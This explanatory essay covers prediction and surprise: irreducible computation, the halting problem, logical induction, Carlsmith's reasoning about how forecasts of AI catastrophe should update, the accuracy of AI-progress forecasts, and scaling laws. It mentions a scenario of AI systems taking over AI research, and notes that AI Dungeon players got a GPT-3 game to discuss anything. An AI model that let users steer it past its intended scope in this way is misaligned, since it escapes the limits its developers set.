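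Rule 30 is a harder case. A common measure of compressibility is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. By that measure, the first billion cells of the centre column are extremely compressible, because a program of a few lines produces them all, although they look random to everyone who has examined them. A short description doesn't guarantee a quick derivation, so to exclude states that merely look random, the condition would also have to limit the program's running time.

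### Does irreducibility rule out approximate forecasts?

Tabatabaei Ghomi has a more basic objection to definitions like Bedau's. He argues that irreducibility can rule out prediction only when the forecast has to be exact, cover every case or reach indefinitely far ahead. No successful science meets those standards. Weather forecasters, for example, use graded scores that reward both accuracy and confidence that matches it. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, the one who claims 60% confidence scores better than the one who claims 90%.

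A coarser description can sometimes make an irreducible system predictable. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that merging blocks of neighbouring cells into single cells turns some apparently irreducible automata into much simpler ones that can be predicted without simulating every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi also cites the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. He repeats an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it exactly for 100 towns, while good approximate routes are easy to find. That estimate is far too high because it assumes a search through every possible route. Mathematicians have used better methods to find provably shortest tours of tens of thousands of points. This supports his general argument, because a problem that is hard in the worst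 case may be manageable, or even exactly solvable, in the cases people meet.

He concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma over what "derive" means. If it means "derive with perfect accuracy", every physical system is emergent, because nobody ever predicts one perfectly. If a good approximation is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to get that approximation.

This shows that irreducible systems can be predictable for practical purposes, but not that they always are. That depends largely on the question. Bedau describes a successful approximate forecast in the Game of Life, which involves running the game from many random grids, counting how often a glider appears within 100 steps and survives for at least 12, and using that frequency as the probability for the next random grid. Most random grids produce a glider. This is a prediction in kind, since it doesn't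 specify where the glider will appear. But the colour of one cell in Rule 30's centre column has no approximate version. The long-run frequency gives a forecast of about 50%, which leaves 1 bit of surprisal whichever colour turns up.

### The halting problem

Some questions about programs have no general solution, even with unlimited time. In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

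Suppose a program $H$ could take any program $P$ and any input, and always output correctly whether $P$ stops on that input. One could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $P$ and uses $H$ to check whether $P$ stops when given its own text as input. If $H$ outputs "stops", $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ outputs "runs for ever", $D$ stops. When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if $H$ outputs that $D$ stops, and stops if $H$ outputs that $D$ runs for ever. $H$ is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

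In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. We can assume that programs that never stop lack the property, because if they have it we can use the opposite property instead. We then choose some program $G$ that has the property. To find out whether a program $P$ stops on an input, we write a new program that first runs $P$ on that input and then behaves like $G$. The new program has the property exactly when $P$ stops, so a reliable test for the property would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't apply to a program's text or running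 time. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input.

Both theorems rule out a single method that is always correct for all programs, but neither prevents anyone from predicting a particular program. For example, a program that only prints the number 7 will clearly stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that the theorems also leave room for many methods that each work for a large class of programs. Some software checkers are always right when they return "yes" or "no" but sometimes return "don't know", which Turing's proof permits. Programmers can also make prediction easier by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, because such programs always stop.

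Even a program a few lines long can be very hard to predict. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it will stop means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The Game of Life contains equally hard cases, because Conway proved that suitable arrangements of gliders and other patterns can carry out any computation. It follows that no program can decide for every starting grid whether the grid will eventually settle down.

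These proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has only $2^n$ possible states, so without outside input it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Running it will in principle show which, but this may take far too long. Wolfram describes Rule 30 on a ring of $n$ cells, where every pattern must repeat within $2^n$ steps. Starting from one black cell, the measured period grows roughly as $2^{0.63n}$. If that trend continues, a ring of 100 cells would take about nine billion billion steps to repeat.

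### Does surprise at a proof show a misunderstanding?

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought surprise was appropriate at the result of an experiment but not at the end of a chain of inference. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) discusses a passage in which he wrote of mathematical demonstrations, "If you are surprised, then you have not understood it yet." On this view, the surprise comes from the reader's limits, such as being unable to keep every step of a long proof in mind.

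In 2005, Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, drew a related distinction between results that surprise and results that confound. A simulation can surprise the scientist who built it because she can't see all the consequences of her assumptions in advance, but she can trace any result back to them. An experiment can also confound her by producing something that existing theory can't explain. This happened to the French physicist Henri Becquerel when photographic plates fogged unexpectedly, which led to the discovery of radioactivity. The philosopher Claus Beisbart gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which undermined the belief that the Earth moves through an invisible medium called the ether. A simulation would have had to assume something about that motion, so it could not have revealed that the assumption was wrong.

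French and Murphy reply that a derivation can disrupt a science as much as an experiment does. Their main example is the three-page paper of 1905 in which Albert Einstein derived the equivalence of mass and energy. He considered a body at rest that sends out two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, with total energy $L$. The pulses balance, so the body does not begin to move. By special relativity, an observer who passes at speed $v$ measures the energy of the light as $L/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, where $c$ is the speed of light. For her, the body has lost more energy than $L$, and the extra loss is

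$$L\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}-1\right)\approx\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{L}{c^2}\,v^2$$

when $v$ is small. This must have come from the body's kinetic energy, which at low speeds is $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Since the body's speed relative to her has not changed, its mass must have fallen by $L/c^2$. In modern notation, $E=mc^2$.

The physicist Lise Meitner heard Einstein present his relation between mass and energy in 1909 and wrote 55 years later that it had been "overwhelmingly new and surprising". Physicists already knew of a similar relation for electromagnetic radiation. Einstein's achievement was to derive the relation from general principles about space and time. Special relativity explains the result easily, but the older electromagnetic physics could not have explained it in this way, so whether it counts as confounding depends on which theory one takes as given. French and Murphy prefer the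 philosopher Adrian Currie's term "productive surprise" for results that upset expectations and open up new research. Meitner and Otto Frisch later used Einstein's formula to explain nuclear fission.

They also argue that Einstein's proof is too short for Wittgenstein's explanation to work. This is less convincing, because the length of a proof determines how long it takes to check but is a poor guide to how hard the result was to foresee. The birthday calculation takes a few minutes, yet its result surprises almost everybody. Meitner also recalled that in 1909 she had not yet realised the full implications of relativity, which is roughly what Wittgenstein would have predicted.

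Deductive surprise can be valuable even if Wittgenstein is right about its cause. A surprised reader learns that she was wrong about, or had missed, some of what follows from her beliefs, and people often do a calculation to find that out. A weaker form of Morgan's distinction also still holds. French and Murphy accept that only an experiment brings new evidence from the world. Einstein's derivation could show what followed from his premises, but not that they were true.

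### A program without a theory

A trained neural network is an awkward case for Morgan's distinction. It is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and the input can recalculate the output, if the program records any random choices it makes. In this respect the network resembles a simulation, so its results should be able to surprise but not confound.

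However, Morgan's argument requires more than recalculation, because in her account the scientist sets the model's constraints and can use them to re-examine an unexpected result. In a neural network, an automatic training procedure, rather than a person, sets the individual weights, often adjusting millions or billions of them until the outputs fit the training data. A developer can trace an output back through every multiplication and still not know why the weights have those values or what they contribute to the result.

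Researchers had the weights of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network, but they did not learn from reading them that it lacked the butterfly effect. They had to disturb the starting state and observe what happened. Atmospheric theory didn't explain the result either, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues had to train and compare other networks to find an explanation, much as an experimenter compares samples. For anyone who expected GraphCast to behave like the atmosphere, the result met both of Morgan's conditions for confounding, because it was surprising and the available theory could not explain it.

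A defender of Morgan could reply that the network is partly a record of nature rather than a pure simulation, because its training data came from the real atmosphere. She could also say that the explanation was always implicit in the data and the training procedure, and that people had failed to work it out. Both replies are reasonable, but she would then have to accept that people can trace a result without being able to explain it. Scientists can usually do both with an ordinary simulation, while Becquerel could at first do neither when his plates fogged. With a trained network, people can always reproduce the result from known numbers, but they may have no theory that would have led them to expect it.

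### Probabilities for unproved statements

Standard probability theory does not allow for surprise at a deduction. If $A$ logically implies $B$, the probability of $B$ must be at least as high as that of $A$. Someone who is certain of a set of premises must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who follows the laws of probability exactly, meets this requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

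Suppose a reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability knows Rule 30 and its starting row. These determine the colour of the trillionth cell in the centre column, so she already gives the correct colour a probability of 1, and its surprisal is zero. A real person who says "50%" breaks the laws of probability, but it is hard to see what else they should say, because working out the answer directly would take on the order of 10²⁴ cell updates.

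Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a standard for reasoners like her in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable procedure keeps proving and refuting statements. The traders are computer programs, and each must compute its trades in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days the market has run. The prices meet the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

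This requirement keeps the prices sensible in several ways. Suppose a share in a statement and a share in its negation together cost 90 cents. A trader can buy both and gain 10 cents whichever is true, so prices that allowed this for ever would violate the requirement. Or suppose a trader notices that $n^2+n$ has been even for every $n$ checked, while shares in the next case still cost 60 cents. The trader will keep buying and winning until the price rises towards a dollar, which can happen before anybody proves the general statement. If the colours in Rule 30's centre column have no pattern that such a trader can exploit, and half of them are black, then the price of a share in an uncalculated cell being black will settle near 50 cents. Once somebody calculates the cell, the price moves to zero or one dollar.

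Garrabrant and his co-authors also give an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it considers more of the possible traders and gives each a budget that limits its losses. It then works out what they would buy and sell at every set of prices, and chooses prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. They prove that each price converges, that the final prices obey the laws of probability, and that a statement the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between zero and one dollar.

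The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so we can't tell from them when the price of a particular statement will become accurate. Mathematical evidence can mislead for a very long time. Wolfram gives the example of the logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. The estimate is too high in every case anyone has calculated, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan believed it always would be. But it must be too low somewhere below 10³¹⁷, although nobody has found an exact number where this happens. A trader who bet on the pattern for each new number would have won every time so far. A mathematician who was 99.9% sure of the general statement before John Littlewood disproved it in 1914 would have faced a surprisal of about 10 bits, even though the disproof relied on no new observation.

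## Why do people fail to expect what they have already predicted?

People can be shaken by an outcome they have already worked out, believed and even announced. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this happening to him. He had worked for years on the risk that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the newest ones, part of him was still surprised, and he became more worried.

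### Head and gut

Carlsmith distinguishes between what people conclude by explicit reasoning, which he calls the head, and what their gut expects. His first example is young men who set out for war among flags and smiling relatives and are then shocked by the reality. Some have a false picture of war. Others would have said beforehand that the trenches would be horrible and that they would probably watch friends die, but this accurate picture was too abstract to affect them. Similarly, everyone knows that they will die, but a doctor's estimate in months can still change how a person sees the rest of their life.

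Carlsmith can partly reconstruct what he would have predicted about AI. He knew about scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average error to its size, data and training computation, and he had no particular reason to think that progress would stop. He had also used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and a smarter Siri isn't hard to imagine. Yet talking aloud to a somewhat smarter system surprised him.

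The clearest case is Carlsmith's reaction to a simulated village. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in an environment like the computer game *The Sims* and organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of the village, his gut feeling shifted towards the idea that we live in a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it and would have given a very high probability to seeing something like the village.

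Carlsmith calls this "noticing your non-confusion", a friend's phrase. Confusion is a sign that one's explicit beliefs have missed something. In the village case, his explicit beliefs were fine, but his gut expectations didn't reflect them. He treats the feeling of "oh, duh" as evidence of this kind of mistake.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) gives a more recent example. People who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI systems would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, Alexander met company founders who told him their systems were making large profits on prediction markets and beating the stock market. He believes them, though such claims are hard for outsiders to check. He asks readers what they had expected the moment to look like, and concedes that, in retrospect, it would naturally look like this.

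### Why today's credence limits tomorrow's

A person's credence in a statement is the probability they give it. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, a hypothetical model when Carlsmith wrote, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her credence in a catastrophe today should then be

$$0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.1=0.42.$$

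In general, today's credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Carlsmith worries that people estimate a later credence, such as the 50% here, without properly imagining the situation. If GPT-6 feels remote, she may put that figure at 20% instead, which gives an overall risk of 18%. When the model arrives and she sees what it can do, her credence jumps to 50%.

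This inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe (ignoring the difficulty of collecting), and she agrees in advance to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, so she expects to gain $10 from the sale. But when GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 and has to sell it for $30, losing $20.

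The averaging rule also limits how far she can expect her credence to rise. Let her credence now be $p$, and let $q$ be the chance that it will later be at least $k$ times as high. Credences can't be negative, so the average of her future credences is at least $q\times kp$, even if every other possibility takes her to zero. Therefore

$$p\ge q\times kp,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{1}{k}.$$

She should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The limit also applies to the chance that it *ever* gets that high, even if it falls again afterwards. If she writes down her credence when it first reaches $kp$, or her final credence if it never does, the average of what she might write down is still $p$, so the same argument works.

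There is a similar limit for any single observation. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is everything she learns, then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

An observation with a surprisal of 1 bit can at most double a Bayesian's credence in a hypothesis, and one of 3 bits can multiply it by at most eight. If Carlsmith had given a 90% chance to seeing something like the village, then learning only that it existed should have raised his credence in the simulation hypothesis by no more than a ninth of its earlier value.

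That calculation depends on how Carlsmith describes what he saw. "Something like the village" is a prediction about the kind of thing he would see, and he may have expected the details much less. If the characters had behaved in a way he thought very unlikely, that could justify a larger change. He doesn't claim that they did, and he doubts that the village differed in any important way from AI agents in earlier games. The soldiers have a better case for a larger change, since they can learn things from the details of a war that "the trenches will be horrible" leaves out.

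### Carlsmith's 5%

In 2021 Carlsmith published a report that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. It also gave a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Since nearly all the risk comes from worlds in which they do, the risk in those worlds had to be about

$$\frac{0.05}{0.65}\approx 0.077.$$

So he was predicting that, faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk, although by his own rule he should have given himself no more than a 50% chance of doing so.

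The limits are severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that credence should give at most a 1-in-50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. Such a person might see an impressive new model and begin to feel that the risk could be 1%. But if they had given the model a better than even chance of being that impressive, its quality alone can't justify going above 0.00004%. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all, which Carlsmith suspects is a bigger source of their disagreement. The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

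### When a predictable change is reasonable

Carlsmith explains that a rational person can sometimes tell which way her credence will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change she should expect is zero.

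The same thing can happen with a risk that depends on an uncertain technology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology arrives and a 10% risk of disaster if it does. The risk is 5% now and will go to either 10% or zero. It is equally likely to rise or fall, and the 50% chance of doubling is the maximum that the rule allows.

If a risk depends on something that will probably happen, people's estimate of that risk will probably rise. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, an AI researcher, with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the people on board, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will learn this from a sign after one mile. They should therefore be 80% confident that they will see no sign and that their estimate of the risk will rise to 10%, even though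 they will probably survive. Somebody who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be disastrous may be in the same position, and can reasonably expect to become more worried before becoming less worried.

A credence can even rise steadily for years. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a case in which either someone finds a way to make AI safe or there is a catastrophe. Suppose each possibility has a 50% chance, and that a solution, if there is one, is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. After one year without a solution, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5/0.95, or 53%. After five years it is 67%, and after nine it is 91%. It would still have been wrong to start at 91%, because each year a solution might have appeared and reduced the probability to zero.

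These examples don't justify every increase. The people in the boat can go from 8% to 10% when they see no sign, but not to 50%. The example assumes that they can't hear how big the waterfall is until they have almost reached it. Carlsmith thinks some AI risks may be like that, though he expects clues to most of them. If clues arrive early, people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to point towards the truth. He says it is a warning sign if they secretly expect to become more worried.

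A reader commenting on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes another mistake. Suppose several people announce, one after another, that they now believe something, all relying on the same piece of evidence. A listener who treats each announcement as fresh evidence will become too confident. Her credence has a clear upward trend, but she should reverse some of the increases instead of extrapolating the trend.

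### Does the gut ever know better?

Carlsmith used to treat his own lack of visceral fear as evidence that the arguments for AI risk might be wrong. He still thinks gut feelings can be an important signal, and warns that people who urge others to ignore them may be trying to bypass a useful defence. But a lack of fear is weak evidence against a risk when people would feel none whether or not the risk was real. Healthy young people, for example, don't viscerally expect to die, which is no evidence that they won't.

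People can also make the opposite error. Someone afraid of flying can predict that, once on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. The limits on future credences apply only when a person expects their future self to judge the evidence sensibly. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He thinks that finding an advanced AI less frightening than he had imagined should count just as much as finding it more frightening.

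People also sometimes change a probability merely by thinking. Carlsmith imagines someone estimating the chance that the next president will be a potato. She first says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the averaging rule, she should have given such a change less than a one-in-a-billion chance, but making it is hardly irrational. The rule describes an ideal Bayesian reasoner, not a real person who is still thinking. If an earlier estimate was badly thought out, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving straight to a better one. Keeping the new number low to look consistent would be a second mistake.

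Making gut feelings match beliefs can also do harm. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, describes coming to feel, and not only believe, that death was certain and that AI was dangerous. It reports that depression, less motivation to work and less clear thinking outweighed somewhat better judgement about AI safety. This is one person's experience, and the note mentions other difficulties at the time that may have contributed. Carlsmith replied that how to live with such beliefs is a separate question from whether they are accurate, and that both matter.

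People can check their numbers for consistency without feeling any of this. They can estimate the probability of each scenario and the risk in each one, then compare the overall risk these imply with the one they had given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* partly used this approach, asking forecasters about catastrophes under specific scenarios of AI progress.

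### How did forecasts of AI compare with the results?

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects numerical forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, found that no model could solve any of the hard problems without external tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems.

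This error is smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the report. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had solved one each, and three in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. Still, they had expected it to take about five years to reach this level.

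The panel made a similar error in spring 2026 when forecasting the 80% time horizon, a measure of AI progress used by the research organisation METR. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes 80% of the software tasks that take a human expert an hour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model from the AI company Anthropic with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

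The surprises were larger in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about long-term risks and related near-term events. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The surprisals are 5.4 and 3.5 bits. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

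*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the forecaster Benjamin Todd admits that he had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

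### Why were so many forecasts too low?

In these cases the stated forecasts were themselves too low, so gut feeling can't be the whole explanation. Todd blames two mistakes in his own early forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would predict 10%.

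Forecasting a value halfway between two plausible trends can be sensible. But if the faster trend continues, forecasts on many different tests will all be too low for the same reason. A long list of low forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most were recruited through a newsletter and posts about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they are not typical of the public or even of AI experts.

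| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
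| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% around the time of the survey. In dollar terms, the revenue forecast was the furthest off. Its starting figure was out of date, but revenue grew almost fivefold even from the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion, while many forecasters assumed it would double or triple. Forecasters also greatly overestimated public concern about AI.

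Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in an older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not.

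By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations slightly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. A single rise like this is compatible with the averaging rule, but if the panel expects further rises on average, it should raise its forecast now.

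### A date that moved later

Forecasts on the website Metaculus seem at first to show the opposite. At the end of August 2025, the median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. Two months later it was 17 October 2027, and by 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. Before these delays, the median had become earlier, moving from 21 October 2027, when fewer people had answered, to 19 April 2027.

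The median forecast can move later even if forecasters don't expect slower progress than before. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of the system arriving by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. A straight line between those dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival by 26 July 2026. The system hadn't arrived by then, which left only the other 64% of the forecast. The new median should be halfway through that 64%, at about the 68th percentile of the old forecast. The old 75th percentile was 5 June 2030, which puts the new median in 2029.

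So a group that kept its August 2025 forecast, and learned only that nothing had happened yet, would have moved its date to 2029. The actual median moved to August 2028. By this rough calculation, the forecasters came to expect somewhat *faster* progress than their old forecast implied. The calculation doesn't account for changes in who was forecasting, and it can't show whether either date was good.

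### Warnings that organisations don't act on

An organisation can also predict an event but not expect it, in the sense that it doesn't prepare. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School and Michael Watkins, a professor of management, call the results "predictable surprises". Their main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. MBA Depot's *Predictable Surprises* summarises their claim that clear warning signs precede many disasters and that leaders either miss or deliberately ignore them. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman applies the idea to airline security before 2001 and to the New Orleans levees that failed during Hurricane Katrina.

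According to Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, an organisation has to recognise a threat, make it a priority and mobilise the resources to stop it. If it fails at any of these stages, it will not stop the threat. For example, an engineer may report that a levee is too weak, and her managers may believe her but put other repairs first. Or they may make the levee a priority but fail to get the money.

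Bazerman and Watkins give psychological, organisational and political reasons for such failures. One psychological reason is that people tend to think things are better than they are. According to the table of contents given by the bookseller Schweitzer, the political part of their book deals with special-interest groups. A company that would have to pay for a safety rule has a strong reason to oppose it, while each of the many people it would protect may have little reason to campaign for it. In such a case, everybody could predict the disaster and feel that it was coming, but still fail to prevent it.

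It is often unclear whether people missed a warning or noticed it and did nothing. Bazerman thinks the truth is often "somewhere in the middle". Busy people see something puzzling, suspect they won't like the explanation, and don't look further, which lets them say honestly that they didn't know.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* distinguishes between kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. At Enron, people misread the warning signs because the signs seemed to fit what the organisation already believed. At Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, people noticed the signs but did not act. Before the recall of millions of Firestone tires from Ford Explorers, nobody in the organisation had enough information to see the whole problem. Barings is the best example of a known warning. In the Firestone case, there may have been no prediction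 to believe or ignore, because nobody had combined the information.

All these examples come from organisations that suffered a disaster. Judging how much a warning should have counted also requires knowing how many equally serious warnings the same managers received about things that never happened. If they received a hundred and only one came true, ignoring that one would be more understandable, though it might still have been a mistake, especially if checking took little time or money.

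## What can be predicted about an AI model before it is trained?

Before a company trains a large language model, it can usually forecast how well the model will predict text, but forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder.

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is surprisal in different units, with 1 bit equal to about 0.69 units of loss. If the model gave the right token an 8% chance, its loss is about 2.5, or 3.6 bits. The average loss over a large body of text is therefore the model's average surprisal per token.

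### How to fit a scaling law

Scaling laws forecast this average loss. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use a common form:

$$L(C)=\alpha C^{-\beta}+\gamma.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the network's weights) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, where $\alpha$ sets its size and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks. The constant $\gamma$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next.

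To fit the formula, a developer trains several small models with the same design and mix of data, measures their losses, and finds the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best match them. As an invented example, suppose that models trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations have losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. If $\gamma$ is 1.70, the removable parts are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 0.8. Two more tenfold increases, to 10²² operations, would reduce it to 0.82, giving a forecast loss of 2.52. Real fits need more than three models, because a formula with three unknowns can match almost any three points.

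The forecast assumes that the developer scales everything up in proportion. A widely used version of the law, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

If the developer makes the model bigger but adds no data, the last term stays the same and sets a limit on the improvement.

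### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average loss is predictable even though its specific abilities are not. Scaling laws fitted the loss closely over several orders of magnitude of compute. But on three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the answers right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

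Gopher, a model from Google DeepMind, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and his co-authors compared the loss to a seasonal average and a particular ability to the weather on one day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text on which developers measure the loss, so a model's performance on it can change a great deal with little effect on the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right digit rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00022, which is too small to notice on a graph.

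They thought this combination would encourage companies to build models whose abilities they didn't know. A company can justify the cost of a larger model because it knows that the loss will fall and that performance on many tasks tends to improve as the loss falls. But it can't tell which new abilities the model will have, or whether some will be harmful. Even after training, an ability may remain unknown until somebody gives the model the right input. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss anything, even though it seemed to have a single purpose.

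### Emergent abilities

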